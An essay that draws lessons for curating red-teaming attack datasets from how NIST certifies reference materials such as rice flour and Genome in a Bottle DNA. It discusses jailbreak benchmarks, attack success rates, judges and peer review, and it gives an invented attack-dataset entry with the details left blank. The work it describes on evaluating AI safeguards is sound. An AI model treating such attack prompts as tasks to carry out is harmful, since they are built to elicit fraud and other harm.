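# Lessons from certified reference materials for curating red-teaming datasets

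## Attack datasets, shared catalogs and missing peer review

An attack dataset is a collection of prompts or tasks meant to elicit behavior that an AI system should refuse or avoid. Many people in the field call it a red-teaming dataset, after the military exercise in which some of a force's own members play the enemy. Companies, academics and government testers run these datasets against large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to see how often the safeguards fail. Testers who don't want to write hundreds of prompts can use an existing dataset, often from a public list, but many of these datasets were never peer reviewed, and testers must decide how far to trust them.

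Laboratory scientists face a similar decision whenever they use a sample from another laboratory. They rely on reference materials, which their producers have shown to be homogeneous and stable enough for a stated use in measurement. A certified reference material also has a certificate, which gives the value of some property, the uncertainty of that value and its traceability, meaning the documented chain of calibrations that connects the value to a recognized reference. A laboratory that wants to check its method for measuring lead in soil can buy a jar of soil with a certified lead content, measure it and compare the results. The buyer trusts the soil without journal peer review because the producer backs the certificate with a long program of measurement and is ready to answer for it.

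### What an attack dataset contains

The core is a list of prompts, usually with a label on each for the kind of harm. An invented entry, with the harmful details left blank, might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 0042 |
| Prompt | Write a message that tricks PERSON into revealing SECRET. |
| Harm category | Fraud |
| Source | Written by the dataset's makers |
| Success criterion | The response contains a usable message |

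Even this small entry involves several decisions. Another maker could file the prompt under privacy. A strict maker would count the attack as successful only if the message might fool someone, while a lenient one would accept anything short of a refusal. Some makers leave out the last row, so each user has to supply a criterion.

The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Some dataset makers release a judge along with their prompts. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met against a given system. For example, if the judge counts 30 of 200 goals as met, the rate is 15%. The rate depends on the model, the prompts and the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge scores a response against a written criterion and does not measure how much harm the response could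 do.

Prompts and a scoring rule together make a benchmark, which *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community uses to compare models. For AI agents, which can send email or run code, the test items are often tasks in a simulated environment. According to *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), existing benchmarks for jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safety training) differ in how they define harm, build attacks, choose systems to test and score responses.

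### Catalogs and the SafetyPrompts review

A catalog is a shared list from which evaluators pick datasets or evaluations to run. It saves them from searching through thousands of papers and lets them compare entries by size, language and license. Some catalogs, such as Inspect Evals, also supply the code that runs each evaluation. Being listed in a catalog can easily look like an endorsement, even if the compilers didn't intend one.

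SafetyPrompts.com is a useful example because its compilers documented how they built it. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open datasets for evaluating or improving the safety of language models. The compilers started in January 2024 with 44 datasets from prior work and their own knowledge of the field. Advertising the site on Twitter and Reddit brought in 51 more, and following the references in the datasets' publications then added another 49.

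To qualify, a dataset had to consist of text, work as a prompt, and be publicly available on GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and data. It also had to focus explicitly on safety, broadly defined to include topics from social bias to jailbreaking, and to have appeared before December 17, 2024. License and language did not matter. Two authors reviewed each candidate, but none of the inclusion rules concerned the quality of the prompts or labels. Röttger and colleagues say they made no quality judgments, mainly because the datasets serve different purposes and their usefulness depends on context. This is a reasonable choice for a catalog of a field, but it leaves users to judge the quality of the datasets themselves.

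Of the 144 datasets, 32 (22%) had not gone through traditional peer review: 28 had only an arXiv preprint, a manuscript posted online without waiting for review, and 4 had only a blog post. Some of the preprints were probably still under review at the cutoff, so the share that is never reviewed is probably smaller. The figure also covers safety datasets of every kind, including 33 on social bias, while the authors counted only 13 datasets since August 2023 designed specifically around jailbreaking or similar adversarial prompting. The share among attack datasets alone could therefore be higher or lower.

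These figures are now out of date. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, lists 195 safety benchmarks from 2018 to 2026, of which 46 appear only as preprints. Solanke reports this share as 36%, which is correct only if the base is the roughly 128 benchmarks with a known venue; the share of all 195 is 24%. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 benchmarks, using a definition that also includes ethics and privacy. The three collections follow different rules, so they cannot show whether peer review is becoming more or less common. They do suggest that a substantial minority of the field's shared tests circulate without peer review. One of these is AdvBench, a 2023 attack dataset that Solanke credits with more than 2,600 citations.

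### What conference reviewers check

Most datasets in the SafetyPrompts review were published through a conference or journal. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has run a separate track for datasets since 2021. Under its 2026 guidelines, every reviewer of a new dataset must check that it has a valid file in Croissant, a machine-readable format for describing datasets, and that the file covers biases, limits, intended use and sensitive information (NeurIPS, 2026). Reviewers must also confirm that they can open the data without contacting the authors and that the paper follows the anonymity rules, and they must read an automated report on the metadata.

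NeurIPS also tells reviewers to scrutinize how the authors collected and curated the data, and to judge which claims the dataset can support and under what assumptions. In the track's hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) requires authors to describe their annotation procedure and quality control, and to list the uses for which they have and have not established validity.

People who post preprints don't have to do this much, and the requirements seem to improve reviews. In a NeurIPS survey after the 2025 round, 58% of the 851 authors who responded said the new hosting and metadata rules had led to fairer or more thorough reviews.

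Still, nearly everything on the mandatory list concerns the dataset's description and access to it, not its contents. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, offer a likely reason. They sorted ten common review criteria by whether a reviewer can establish the truth at the time of the decision, and rated only completeness of reporting as relatively reliable. A reviewer has some of the evidence for technical soundness and reproducibility, while the evidence for significance does not exist yet. The classification rests on argument, not measurement, but it fits the NeurIPS list well, because the mandatory checks are the ones a reviewer can settle from the submission itself.

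### Items, versions and other uses

The NeurIPS guidelines contain no instruction to go through a dataset item by item. In the 2025 survey, 11% of the 155 reviewers who responded had relied on the paper alone, without opening the dataset. This figure is rough, since it represents about 17 people from a track with 2,680 reviewers. It may well be too low, because people who answer a survey about reviewing are probably more diligent than the rest. There is also no way to tell how many rows the other respondents read.

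A complete check can take far longer than peer review allows. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes how seven annotators spent about two years reviewing the labels in a collection of scanned documents, while the main reviewing period for NeurIPS 2026 lasted four weeks. Software can't easily replace human reviewers. On the test portion of that collection, an automated method estimated an error rate of 2.0 to 6.0%, while the human review found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. However, lack of time is a weaker excuse for not checking many attack datasets. Röttger and colleagues counted 42 safety datasets with at most a thousand entries, and one person could read a thousand short prompts in a few days.

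Peer reviewers miss some errors. MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark, was published at ICLR, another leading conference, and *Jais 3* (2026) cites a later estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. The developers of the Jais 3 language model also audited 15 Arabic benchmark sets and removed 3,634 of 69,168 items (5.3%). The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across the sets.

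Errors are easier to establish in exam questions, which have right answers, than in attack datasets, where the labels themselves are disputed. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) re-examines responses that several published datasets had labeled as successful jailbreaks. A stricter automated judge rejected a substantial fraction of them because they were inaccurate, off topic or lacked the required structure. Nobody independently established whether the original labels or the stricter judge was right, but a user who relies on the published labels also accepts a definition of success that others reject.

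Peer review also doesn't cover later versions of a dataset. NeurIPS (2026) reserves the right to remove a paper if its dataset changes so much that the original reviews no longer apply, but only until the proceedings appear. After that, authors can edit the dataset as they like. Users make changes too, often because the code doesn't run otherwise. For *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to run the code of 31 safety benchmarks, and only 39% supplied code that worked without modification. Several failed because OpenAI had changed the software library they depended on. One tester rewrote the calls to the library, while the other wrapped or patched the library to keep the old calls working, so both evaluated models with code that no reviewer had seen. Neglect is also common, as 137 of Solanke's 195 benchmarks have stale GitHub repositories.

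Reviewers judge a dataset against its makers' stated purpose, but someone who finds it in a catalog may have a different one. Reuse is common, and 34 of the 59 datasets from 2024 in the SafetyPrompts review took some or all of their entries from older datasets. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces how errors in a source can reappear unchanged in later benchmarks, sometimes across many generated variants, because the later makers assume the old labels are correct.

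A model's safety ranking can also depend on the choice of dataset. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four benchmarks and compared the safety rankings. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.10. The benchmarks cover different risks, so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences in how well a model resists each kind of attack. But an evaluator who picks one of the four from a catalog and reports the result as "safety" in general could get a quite different ranking from a colleague who picks another.

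### What readers want from peer review

Peer review therefore does not guarantee a sound dataset. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts examined 445 peer-reviewed language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Almost every one had a weakness in its definitions, tasks, metrics or claims. Only 53.4% of the papers presented evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

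A dataset does not need peer review to be sound, either. Its makers or users can do the necessary work on its prompts, labels and documentation without a referee, as the Jais 3 developers did when they audited benchmarks made by others. The lack of a review is still a fair reason to examine a dataset more closely, because it may mean that nobody outside the original team has examined it.

Popularity is a poor substitute for peer review. Chu and colleagues found that a benchmark's citation rate correlated strongly with the prominence of its best-known author (0.71), but not significantly with any of their measures of code quality. Those measures don't directly assess the prompts, but it would be surprising if citations tracked the quality of the data when they don't track the quality of the code.

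A reader who asks whether an attack dataset is peer-reviewed usually wants to know whether anyone other than its makers examined the items, whether the copy in the catalog is the one they examined, whether a result on it means what the label suggests, and whether somebody will correct any errors. For a jar of certified soil, the certificate and the producer cover much of this. For attack datasets, the question is what evidence could provide the assurance that readers now expect from peer review.

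## A NIST reference material from production to certificate

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, sells rice flour in 50-gram bottles. Food laboratories buy it to check whether their methods measure arsenic and other elements correctly. The flour is a Standard Reference Material (SRM), NIST's trademarked name for its certified reference materials. *Certification of Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour* (Wood, Barber and colleagues, 2022) reports that NIST released its first rice flour in 1978 and replaced it in 1988 and again in 2013.

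The certificate for the 2013 version, SRM 1568b, has gone through every stage a certificate can, including correction and expiry. It often gives only the outcome of a measurement. For the current version, SRM 1568c, Wood and colleagues published the individual results, so outsiders can redo some of the calculations.

### Choosing the quantity and its use

A producer first has to define the measurand, the exact quantity it wants to measure. For SRM 1568b, this is the total amount of each element, in milligrams per kilogram of dry flour. Rice contains arsenic in several chemical forms, or species, so a method that detected only the inorganic ones, which are the most toxic, would measure a different quantity from total arsenic. The results also have to be corrected for moisture. NIST found 6.1 to 6.4% moisture in SRM 1568b, so a laboratory that didn't make this correction would report about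 6% too little arsenic.

Some measurands depend on the procedure used to measure them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) calls these operationally defined measurands in its standard ISO 33401, *Reference materials* (2024), and gives extractable lead in soil as an example. The measured amount depends on how the analyst extracts the lead, so two laboratories can compare results only if they followed the same procedure. An attack success rate is closer to extractable lead than to total arsenic because it changes with the judge.

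The producer also decides what the material is for. According to NIST's certificate, *Standard Reference Material 1568b Rice Flour*, laboratories should use the flour primarily to validate methods for measuring elements in rice flour and similar materials. They can also use it as a check when assigning values to their own control materials. The certified arsenic content applies only to these bottles, not to rice sold in supermarkets.

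### From rice to bottles

NIST made SRM 1568b from material left over from its predecessor, SRM 1568a. The material was a single lot of long-grain rice from Arkansas, ground finely enough to pass through a 425-micrometer sieve. NIST dried the flour for 24 hours at 101 °C and blended it twice in a ceramic-lined blender. It then filled amber bottles through a Teflon-lined hopper and sealed each bottle in an aluminized bag. The ceramic and Teflon presumably kept the equipment from adding metal to flour that laboratories would test for metals. A contractor had irradiated the flour with cobalt-60, probably to kill insects and microbes.

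Records like these provide documentary traceability, meaning a reader can follow the material back to its origin. They are useful if something turns out to be wrong with the rice, but nobody could work out its arsenic content from them.

For SRM 1568c, NIST bought 88 kilograms of brown rice flour from three vendors, blended all of it and filled 1,723 bottles. Because NIST makes the whole stock at once, a single study can cover every bottle, but when the stock runs out, the next batch needs a new study. Arsenic content differs between the two batches, at 0.285 mg/kg in SRM 1568b and 0.367 mg/kg in SRM 1568c, so a laboratory that used the wrong certificate would be off by more than a fifth.

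### Homogeneity

A certified value is useful only if it holds for the bottle the customer receives. Testing a bottle means opening it, so NIST tests a few and infers the values for the rest. For arsenic in SRM 1568b, NIST took two 0.5-gram portions from each of eight bottles.

Results always scatter a little, even within a bottle. The analyst therefore asks whether the bottles differ from one another by more than this scatter would explain. Analysis of variance answers the question with two numbers. MS_within is the variance of portions from the same bottle, pooled over all the bottles. MS_between is the variance of the bottle averages, multiplied by *n*, the number of portions per bottle. If all bottles are alike, the two numbers should be about equal. Real differences between bottles make MS_between larger, and the between-bottle variance follows from the gap:

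s_bb² = (MS_between − MS_within) / n

For SRM 1568c, for example, NIST measured arsenic in two portions from each of ten bottles by neutron activation, irradiating the flour in a reactor and counting the gamma rays that the arsenic then emitted. Calculated from the published results, MS_between is 0.000041 and MS_within is 0.000071, both in (mg/kg)². With n = 2, s_bb² is about −0.000015. A true variance can't be negative, so an analyst would interpret this estimate as no detectable difference between bottles.

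But whether a test detects a difference between bottles depends heavily on the method. NIST also tested twelve bottles by ICP-MS, in which the analyst dissolves the flour in acid and counts the arsenic ions in a mass spectrometer. Two portions from bottle 704 gave 0.391 and 0.209 mg/kg. The typical scatter within a bottle was 0.064 mg/kg, eight times as large as with neutron activation. Differences between bottles would have to be fairly large to show up in data this noisy. A producer who wanted to report that a material was homogeneous could therefore do so by using an imprecise method, which is a good reason to publish the scatter along with the verdict.

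Deciding whether a material is homogeneous also takes judgment. For one arsenic species in SRM 1568c, Wood and colleagues got a p-value of 0.043, just below their 0.05 threshold for detecting a difference between bottles. They still treated the flour as homogeneous. This is defensible because they tested three species, and even in perfectly uniform flour, three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. In SRM 1568b, the test showed significant differences for lead. NIST still reported a lead content but widened its uncertainty to allow for these differences, giving 0.008 ± 0.003 mg/kg.

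A material is homogeneous only down to a certain portion size. A few grains of flour can differ a lot from the bottle's average, so the certificate has to give a minimum portion. For SRM 1568b, the minimum for comparing arsenic results with the certified value is 0.5 grams. For SRM 1568c, the minimum is 0.25 grams for arsenic, 0.5 grams for lead and 0.75 grams for sulfur.

### Stability

Ordinary arsenic doesn't decay, so the total amount in a sealed bottle should barely change. But the flour can take up water or dirt once somebody opens the bottle, and one arsenic species can turn into another.

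The certificate for SRM 1568b describes no separate stability experiment, so the main evidence of stability comes from NIST measuring the old flour again. When NIST reprocessed SRM 1568a, about 25 years after its release, it found some of the original certified values still valid and averaged them with new measurements. For cadmium and mercury, it relied on the old data alone. Years later, the SRM 1568c team ran SRM 1568b as a control alongside the new flour, and Wood and colleagues report that its results agreed with the certified values in all cases. This agreement supports both the old certificate and the new measurements, although an error common to both could go undetected.

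Producers of less durable materials have to do more. *Matrix Certified Reference Materials* (2025), a review of materials that imitate real samples, distinguishes long-term stability in storage from short-term stability during transport and includes both in the uncertainty. ISO 33405, a second 2024 standard titled *Reference materials*, gives guidance on managing the risk that a property will change.

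The period of validity sets when a certification expires. NIST's certification of SRM 1568b was valid until June 20, 2025, provided that the customer stored and handled the material as instructed. If the customer contaminated it, the certification became void immediately.

### Assigning the value

Every measurement method has its own sources of error, so producers prefer to characterize a material by at least two. For total arsenic in SRM 1568b, NIST combined ordinary ICP-MS with a version that separates the arsenic species before measuring them. These methods are only partly independent, since both rely on the same kind of detector. The certified amounts of the species add up to 0.284 mg/kg, close to the certified total of 0.285 mg/kg. This agreement is less reassuring than it seems, because the second method contributed to both figures.

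The evidence for SRM 1568c is stronger. Neutron activation doesn't require dissolving the flour, so a fault in the acid treatment could not affect both methods. Both averages were 0.359 mg/kg. NIST also sent flour to 41 outside laboratories and asked them to measure arsenic with their usual methods. Its final dataset contains results from 19 of them. NIST left out outliers and results from laboratories that gave no method or an incorrect one.

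The results from these 19 laboratories show why laboratories need reference materials. A typical laboratory's three results varied by about 0.008 mg/kg, but the standard deviation between laboratories was 0.029 mg/kg. The lowest laboratory average was 0.286 mg/kg and the highest 0.389 mg/kg, before correction for moisture. A laboratory at either end could not have discovered this disagreement by repeating its own measurement.

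After correction for moisture, the outside laboratories averaged about 0.380 mg/kg, roughly 6% above NIST's own two methods. The certified value, 0.367 ± 0.015 mg/kg, lies between these results, and its interval covers both. NIST could have published a narrower interval based on the close agreement between its own methods, but the outside results suggest that this interval would have been overconfident.

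### The uncertainty budget

Each of these steps leaves some doubt about the value. The producer expresses each doubt as a standard uncertainty, which works like a standard deviation, and adds the squares:

u² = u_char² + u_hom² + u_stab²

Here u_char comes from characterization, u_hom from differences between bottles, and u_stab from possible change over time. Adding their squares assumes the three errors are independent. The producer then multiplies the combined uncertainty u by a coverage factor *k* to get the expanded uncertainty, U = k·u, the figure after the ± sign. *Matrix Certified Reference Materials* gives k = 2 as the usual choice, for a confidence level of about 95%.

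Suppose, using invented figures, that the components are 0.004, 0.003 and 0.002 mg/kg. Their squares add up to 0.000029, so u is 0.0054 and U is 0.011 mg/kg. Eliminating the stability component (0.002) would reduce U only to 0.010, while halving the characterization component (0.004) would reduce it to 0.008. A producer with money for one more experiment should therefore usually spend it on reducing the largest component.

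NIST certified arsenic in SRM 1568b at 0.285 ± 0.014 mg/kg, stating with 95% confidence that the true value lies between 0.271 and 0.299 mg/kg. The certificate does not divide the 0.014 into components, and it mentions an allowance for differences between bottles only for lead. Producers adapt the general three-part budget to their data.

A laboratory's result doesn't have to fall inside the certified interval, because the laboratory's own measurement is uncertain too. Suppose a laboratory measures 0.305 mg/kg with an expanded uncertainty of 0.020. The result is 0.020 above the certified value, while the two uncertainties combine to √(0.014² + 0.020²), or about 0.024. The difference is smaller than the combined uncertainty, so the laboratory has no evidence of a bias.

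### Metrological traceability

A measurement in milligrams per kilogram means little unless the analyst can connect it to the definition of the kilogram. In *Metrological Traceability*, Possolo, Bruce and Watters set out NIST's policy on establishing this connection, called traceability. NIST uses the international definition of traceability, which requires an unbroken chain of calibrations, each contributing to the measurement uncertainty.

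A reader can follow the chain for arsenic in SRM 1568c. The analysts compared the signal from the flour with the signal from a known amount of arsenic, which came from SRM 3103a, a solution with its own NIST certificate. They weighed the flour and the solution on balances they checked against standard masses traceable to the International System of Units. Wood and colleagues included the uncertainty of the solution and of each weighing in their budget.

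The ICP-MS and neutron activation measurements used the same lot of the arsenic solution. If that lot had been 2% too strong, both methods would have been wrong by the same amount and would still have agreed. This makes their otherwise impressive match at 0.359 weaker evidence that the value is correct. The outside laboratories' results give some protection against such an error, at least if those laboratories calibrated with other solutions.

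Traceability also gives the customer only limited assurance. Possolo and colleagues make the provider of a result responsible for supporting a claim of traceability, and the user responsible for assessing it. A laboratory can't claim a traceable result merely because it owns an instrument that NIST calibrated; it has to document the rest of the chain. According to the policy, traceability alone also doesn't guarantee fitness for purpose, since the uncertainty may be too large for the job. For example, NIST certifies calcium in SRM 1568c at 102.3 ± 15.8 mg/kg, an uncertainty of about 15%. That value is fully traceable, but it is of little help to a laboratory that wants to know whether its calcium method is accurate to within 5%.

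### The certificate and its revisions

Under ISO 33401, a certificate should include the intended use, minimum sample size, period of validity, storage and handling instructions, property values with their uncertainties, and a statement of traceability. The producer must also give the certificate's version and the name and function of the officer who approved it, so customers can tell whether they have the latest certificate and who takes responsibility for it.

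NIST's *Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour* (2026) is the current certificate for the rice. The main entries for arsenic in the two versions are:

| | SRM 1568b | SRM 1568c |
|---|---|---|
| Arsenic (mg/kg, dry) | 0.285 ± 0.014 | 0.367 ± 0.015 |
| Portion for arsenic | 0.5 g | 0.25 g or more |
| First certificate | August 2013 | October 2022 |
| Latest revision | June 2021 | March 2026 |
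| Valid until | June 20, 2025 | March 30, 2032 |

In the 2021 revision of SRM 1568b, NIST removed sodium from the table of certified values because the sodium in the flour was not homogeneous. The sodium value had been in a published certificate for almost eight years. During that time, a laboratory with a good method could have measured an unusual portion, missed the certified value and looked for a fault that didn't exist. NIST kept the certified values for arsenic and the other elements, so customers could still use the material for those. The team behind SRM 1568c used a wheat flour as the control for its sodium measurements and SRM 1568b as the control for the other elements.

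NIST could make this correction because it had promised to monitor the flour and notify purchasers of substantive changes. But notification works best for customers who register, and printed certificates become outdated when NIST posts a new version on its website. NIST therefore instructs users in its certificates to check that they have the current version.

NIST can revise a certificate even when the material has not changed. Possolo and colleagues mention a cast iron, SRM 342a, whose 1999 certificate NIST reissued in 2019 after reevaluating the uncertainties of the values.

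### The producer and its assessors

A certificate's reliability depends on the organization that issues it. ISO defines a reference material producer as the body fully responsible for planning the project, deciding on the values and their uncertainties, and issuing the certificate. A producer may hire others to do the measurements, but it can't pass on this responsibility.

ISO 17034, *General requirements for the competence of reference material producers* (2016), sets requirements for each technical step, from production planning to the assignment of values. It also sets organizational requirements. The producer has to remain impartial, keep records, handle complaints, audit itself, and have a procedure for work that turns out not to meet the requirements. That procedure matters a great deal in a case like the sodium, because somebody must have the authority to withdraw a value that customers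 are already using. ISO confirmed the standard in 2022 and approved a project to revise it in December 2025.

ISO 17034 requires producers to assess homogeneity and stability, and ISO 33405 describes methods for doing so. Producers can use other methods if they still meet the requirements of ISO 17034. The statistical methods for homogeneity and stability in ISO 33405 don't cover qualitative properties such as the identity of a species, which ISO 33406 covers instead.

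Producers can declare that they follow ISO 17034, but customers may want an outsider to check. Accreditation bodies do this checking, and most of them cover a single country. They assess producers repeatedly, not just once. In the *RMP Self-assessment Checklist* (2026), a form from Thailand's Bureau of Laboratory Quality Standards, the producer fills in the checklist and the assessor records whether the visit is a first on-site assessment, routine surveillance, a full reassessment or a follow-up.

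Assessors also look at the producer's subcontractors. *Accreditation of reference material producers*, from the Irish accreditation body INAB, requires any testing during production to meet the international standard for testing laboratories, even if a subcontractor does it. *RMP ISO 17034 Standard Application Document* (2021), from Australia's accreditation body NATA, lists what a producer should consider when reviewing a subcontractor, including the methods, the required uncertainty, traceability and the subcontractor's record in proficiency tests. In these tests, many laboratories measure the same sample and compare results.

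The accreditation bodies also check one another, and they recognize one another's work through an arrangement under the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). The American body A2LA joined ILAC's program for reference material producers in July 2020 (A2LA, 2020).

Buying from an accredited producer saves a laboratory work. ILAC's leaflet *Reference Material Producers* (2016), written under the predecessor of ISO 17034, treats an accredited producer's certified values as traceable if they fall within the scope of the accreditation. A laboratory that buys from anyone else has to show for itself that the material is suitable.

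All this is evidence about the producer, and only indirectly about the contents of a jar. Possolo and colleagues point out that accreditation recognizes a laboratory's competence for specific tasks but does not by itself qualify the laboratory to approve any particular product. NIST says it produces its SRMs consistently with ISO 17034, yet it certified a sodium value that it later had to remove. A competent producer makes fewer such mistakes, but the more dependable benefit is that it keeps looking for them and has a way to correct them.

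### Values below full certification

*Matrix Certified Reference Materials* says that producing a fully certified material usually takes years, while customers often want something immediately. NIST partly addresses this by also offering lower grades of values and materials, each with a narrower set of uses.

A single certificate can contain values of more than one grade. NIST certifies a value only when it has investigated or allowed for all known or suspected sources of bias. The values for cobalt, lead and tin in SRM 1568b didn't qualify because NIST had measured each element by only one method and had not determined the purity or identity of the calibration materials. It published them as "reference values" in a separate table, with a warning that the uncertainties might be incomplete. NIST now calls these non-certified values. In the certificate for SRM 1568c, it recommends them for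 developing and harmonizing methods and for process control, but they give no traceability to the International System of Units.

NIST can upgrade a non-certified value to certified after it issues a certificate. When it issued the first certificate for SRM 1568c in 2022, the amounts of the arsenic species were non-certified, although they are among the most useful figures for food safety. Japan's national metrology institute later measured the species as well, and Wood, Barber and colleagues (2026) added its results to a revised edition of *Certification of Standard Reference Material 1568c Rice Flour*. NIST upgraded the values to certified in March 2026. Laboratories could therefore use the provisional figures for more than three years, and they knew from the label how far to rely on them.

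*Metrological Tools for the Reference Materials and Reference Instruments* (Beauchamp, Camara and colleagues, 2020) describes grades for whole materials too. Products that NIST sells simply as Reference Materials rank below SRMs. Their values may or may not be traceable to those of an SRM, and customers can use the materials to compare methods or to check that a method gives steady results. Research-grade test materials rank lower still. NIST uses these to support its own measurements and expects the experience to help it develop higher-grade materials. Users get materials early at every level, and NIST states explicitly what it has not yet established about them.

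### Commutability

A certified value can be correct and still mislead a laboratory if the reference material behaves differently from real samples. Metrologists call a material commutable if it behaves like those samples in a test. The problem is best known from medicine, where producers often have to process blood serum to preserve it.

Suppose a hospital analyzer measures cholesterol correctly in fresh serum from patients. The hospital buys a freeze-dried reference serum, correctly certified at 5.00 millimoles per liter, but drying has altered the serum so that the analyzer's chemicals react with it less strongly, and the machine reads 4.75. Relying on the certificate, the technician concludes that the analyzer reads 5% low and scales up all its results to compensate. This makes every patient's result less accurate, and a patient whose cholesterol is 5.00 now gets a result of 5.26. The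 figures are invented, but reference materials can cause errors in this way.

A laboratory can detect the problem by measuring fresh patient samples and the reference serum with both the routine method and a more trustworthy one. If the two methods agree on the patient samples but disagree on the reference serum, the serum is not commutable for that routine method. It may still be commutable for a method with different chemistry, so a producer can't establish commutability once for all users, the way it can establish the arsenic content of rice. An attack dataset may have a similar problem, since a model might refuse its prompts and still comply with the attacks that real users write.

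*Demonstrating the Comparability of Certified Reference Materials* (Duewer, Lippa and colleagues, 2009) developed ways to test whether materials certified for the same measurand actually agree, and illustrated them with cholesterol and potassium in human serum. This matters when two hospitals calibrate with different products. But using several certified materials doesn't rule out error, because two processed serums could agree perfectly with each other and both differ from fresh blood.

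The standards leave much of the work on commutability to producers and users. ISO 33401 lists it among the information a producer should give where it applies, and ISO 33405 briefly covers when to assess it but gives no technical details. Beauchamp and colleagues assign responsibilities for it to users as well as producers. The risk is fairly small for rice flour, because the material is real rice and NIST recommends it only for rice flour and similar foods. A laboratory testing something less similar, such as infant formula containing a little rice, has to check for itself whether its method works equally well on both.

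## Genome in a Bottle and certificates for identity

The arsenic content of rice flour is a quantity, so a certificate can state how far off the value might be. The label "fraud" on a prompt is a class, which can be wrong but not by a measurable amount. Metrologists call such a property qualitative. Producers make reference materials for qualitative properties too, since a buyer may need to know that a jar of dried leaves contains the right species or that a vial of DNA has a particular sequence.

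These materials have their own standard, ISO 33406, *Approaches for the production of reference materials with qualitative properties* (2024). An overview with the same title (2024) says that the number of such materials has grown steadily in recent years.

Some qualitative properties, such as the species of a maple tree or a harm category, are nominal, meaning that two values can only be the same or different. Others, such as the stage of a cancer, are ordinal. Their values have an order, but the distances between them have no meaning. Severity ratings from 1 to 4 for the prompts in a dataset are also ordinal. Reporting an average severity of 2.4 assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and usually nobody has shown that.

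ISO 33406 contains guidance and no requirements. According to the overview, the committee used "should" and "may" throughout instead of "shall", because the materials vary too much for common technical rules. The binding requirements are still in ISO 17034, the standard for producers' competence. So a producer who mentions ISO 33406 has not promised anything specific, and a buyer still has to read what the producer did.

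### How a producer assigns a class

A producer can rely on provenance, meaning where the material came from. In the final draft of the standard (2023), ISO asks for an unbroken chain of evidence from the origin to the final packaging, and for procedures to keep other materials from getting mixed in. The producer should also confirm the identity in some other way. For an attack dataset, provenance can settle some labels. If the makers copied a prompt from a jailbreak forum and saved the page, their records show that somebody posted it there, though records of a prompt's origin can't show that it counts as fraud.

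Measurement can also establish which class something belongs to. To identify a plastic, for example, an analyst might compare its infrared spectrum with a reference spectrum. One set of criteria in the draft requires every peak to lie within 3 cm⁻¹ of its reference position and the relative intensities to match within 5%. Neither spectrum may contain a peak that the other lacks. Someone building an attack dataset does something similar when they label as harmful every prompt that a classifier scores above 0.8.

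Such criteria can change without the producer's involvement, as when a pharmacopoeia publishes a new edition. ISO therefore tells producers to print the criteria or cite a dated version. Harm categories that follow an AI company's usage policy have the same problem, because a label can become wrong when the company rewrites the policy, even if the prompt stays the same.

Sometimes identification depends on expert judgment. Botanists compare a plant with a voucher specimen, a preserved example that experts have already identified, and pathologists look at tissue under a microscope. Harm labels are closest to these cases. ISO concedes in the draft that it is "somewhat subjective" whether the accumulated evidence is enough to establish identity, and suggests peer review to increase confidence. So metrologists use something like peer review when a class depends on judgment, even though a laboratory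 can trust a certified jar of soil without it.

The draft also recommends combining methods that examine different properties, because any one method can fail to distinguish two substances. For a standard strain of bacteria, the producer might document how it grows, how it looks under a microscope and how it reacts in biochemical tests. Two reviewers who read the same prompt with the same instructions provide much less varied evidence.

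### Confidence in place of uncertainty

Metrological traceability requires a chain of calibrations, so it can't apply to a classification such as the name of a species. It is still needed for the measurements used to classify a material, such as the temperature in a flammability test. For the class itself, the producer can offer documentary traceability, such as NIST's records of where its rice came from. If the producer identified a plant by comparing it with a particular specimen, the documents should name that specimen.

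For a harm label, the equivalent would be a record of the written policy, its version and the people or model that applied it. A user who doubts the label could then repeat the judgment. The record wouldn't make the label correct, but a user needs it to find out what the label was supposed to mean.

The ± sign has no meaning for a class, either. ISO 33406 uses "confidence" for the producer's degree of belief in the assigned value. The producer can express it as a probability, a likelihood ratio or the error rates of the tests, or in words such as "very confident" if the producer explains the scale. ISO does not require a number, because methods for calculating one are still immature.

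*A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that metrology's main guides to uncertainty do not cover classes, and proposes giving each possible class a probability. A prompt might then be labelled "fraud, 0.90; privacy, 0.08; harmless, 0.02" instead of just "fraud".

Error rates are easier to obtain than such probabilities, but also easier to misread. Suppose a checker correctly labels 95% of fraud prompts as fraud and wrongly gives the same label to 2% of all other prompts. If half the prompts in a collection concern fraud, a "fraud" label is right about 98% of the time. With the same error rates, the label is right only about 71% of the time in a collection of ordinary chats where 5% of prompts concern fraud. To judge how far to trust a label, a user therefore needs the error rates and a rough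 idea of how common the class is in the collection.

### A genome in a vial

Genome in a Bottle shows how a producer can handle millions of such classifications at once. A human genome has about three billion letters, in two slightly different copies. Sequencing machines read it in fragments, and software compares these fragments with a reference genome and lists the differences, called variants. Two laboratories can get different lists from the same person's DNA. To help laboratories find their errors, NIST hosts the Genome in a Bottle consortium, which has characterized seven human genomes. A laboratory can buy a vial of the DNA, sequence it and compare its list with the consortium's.

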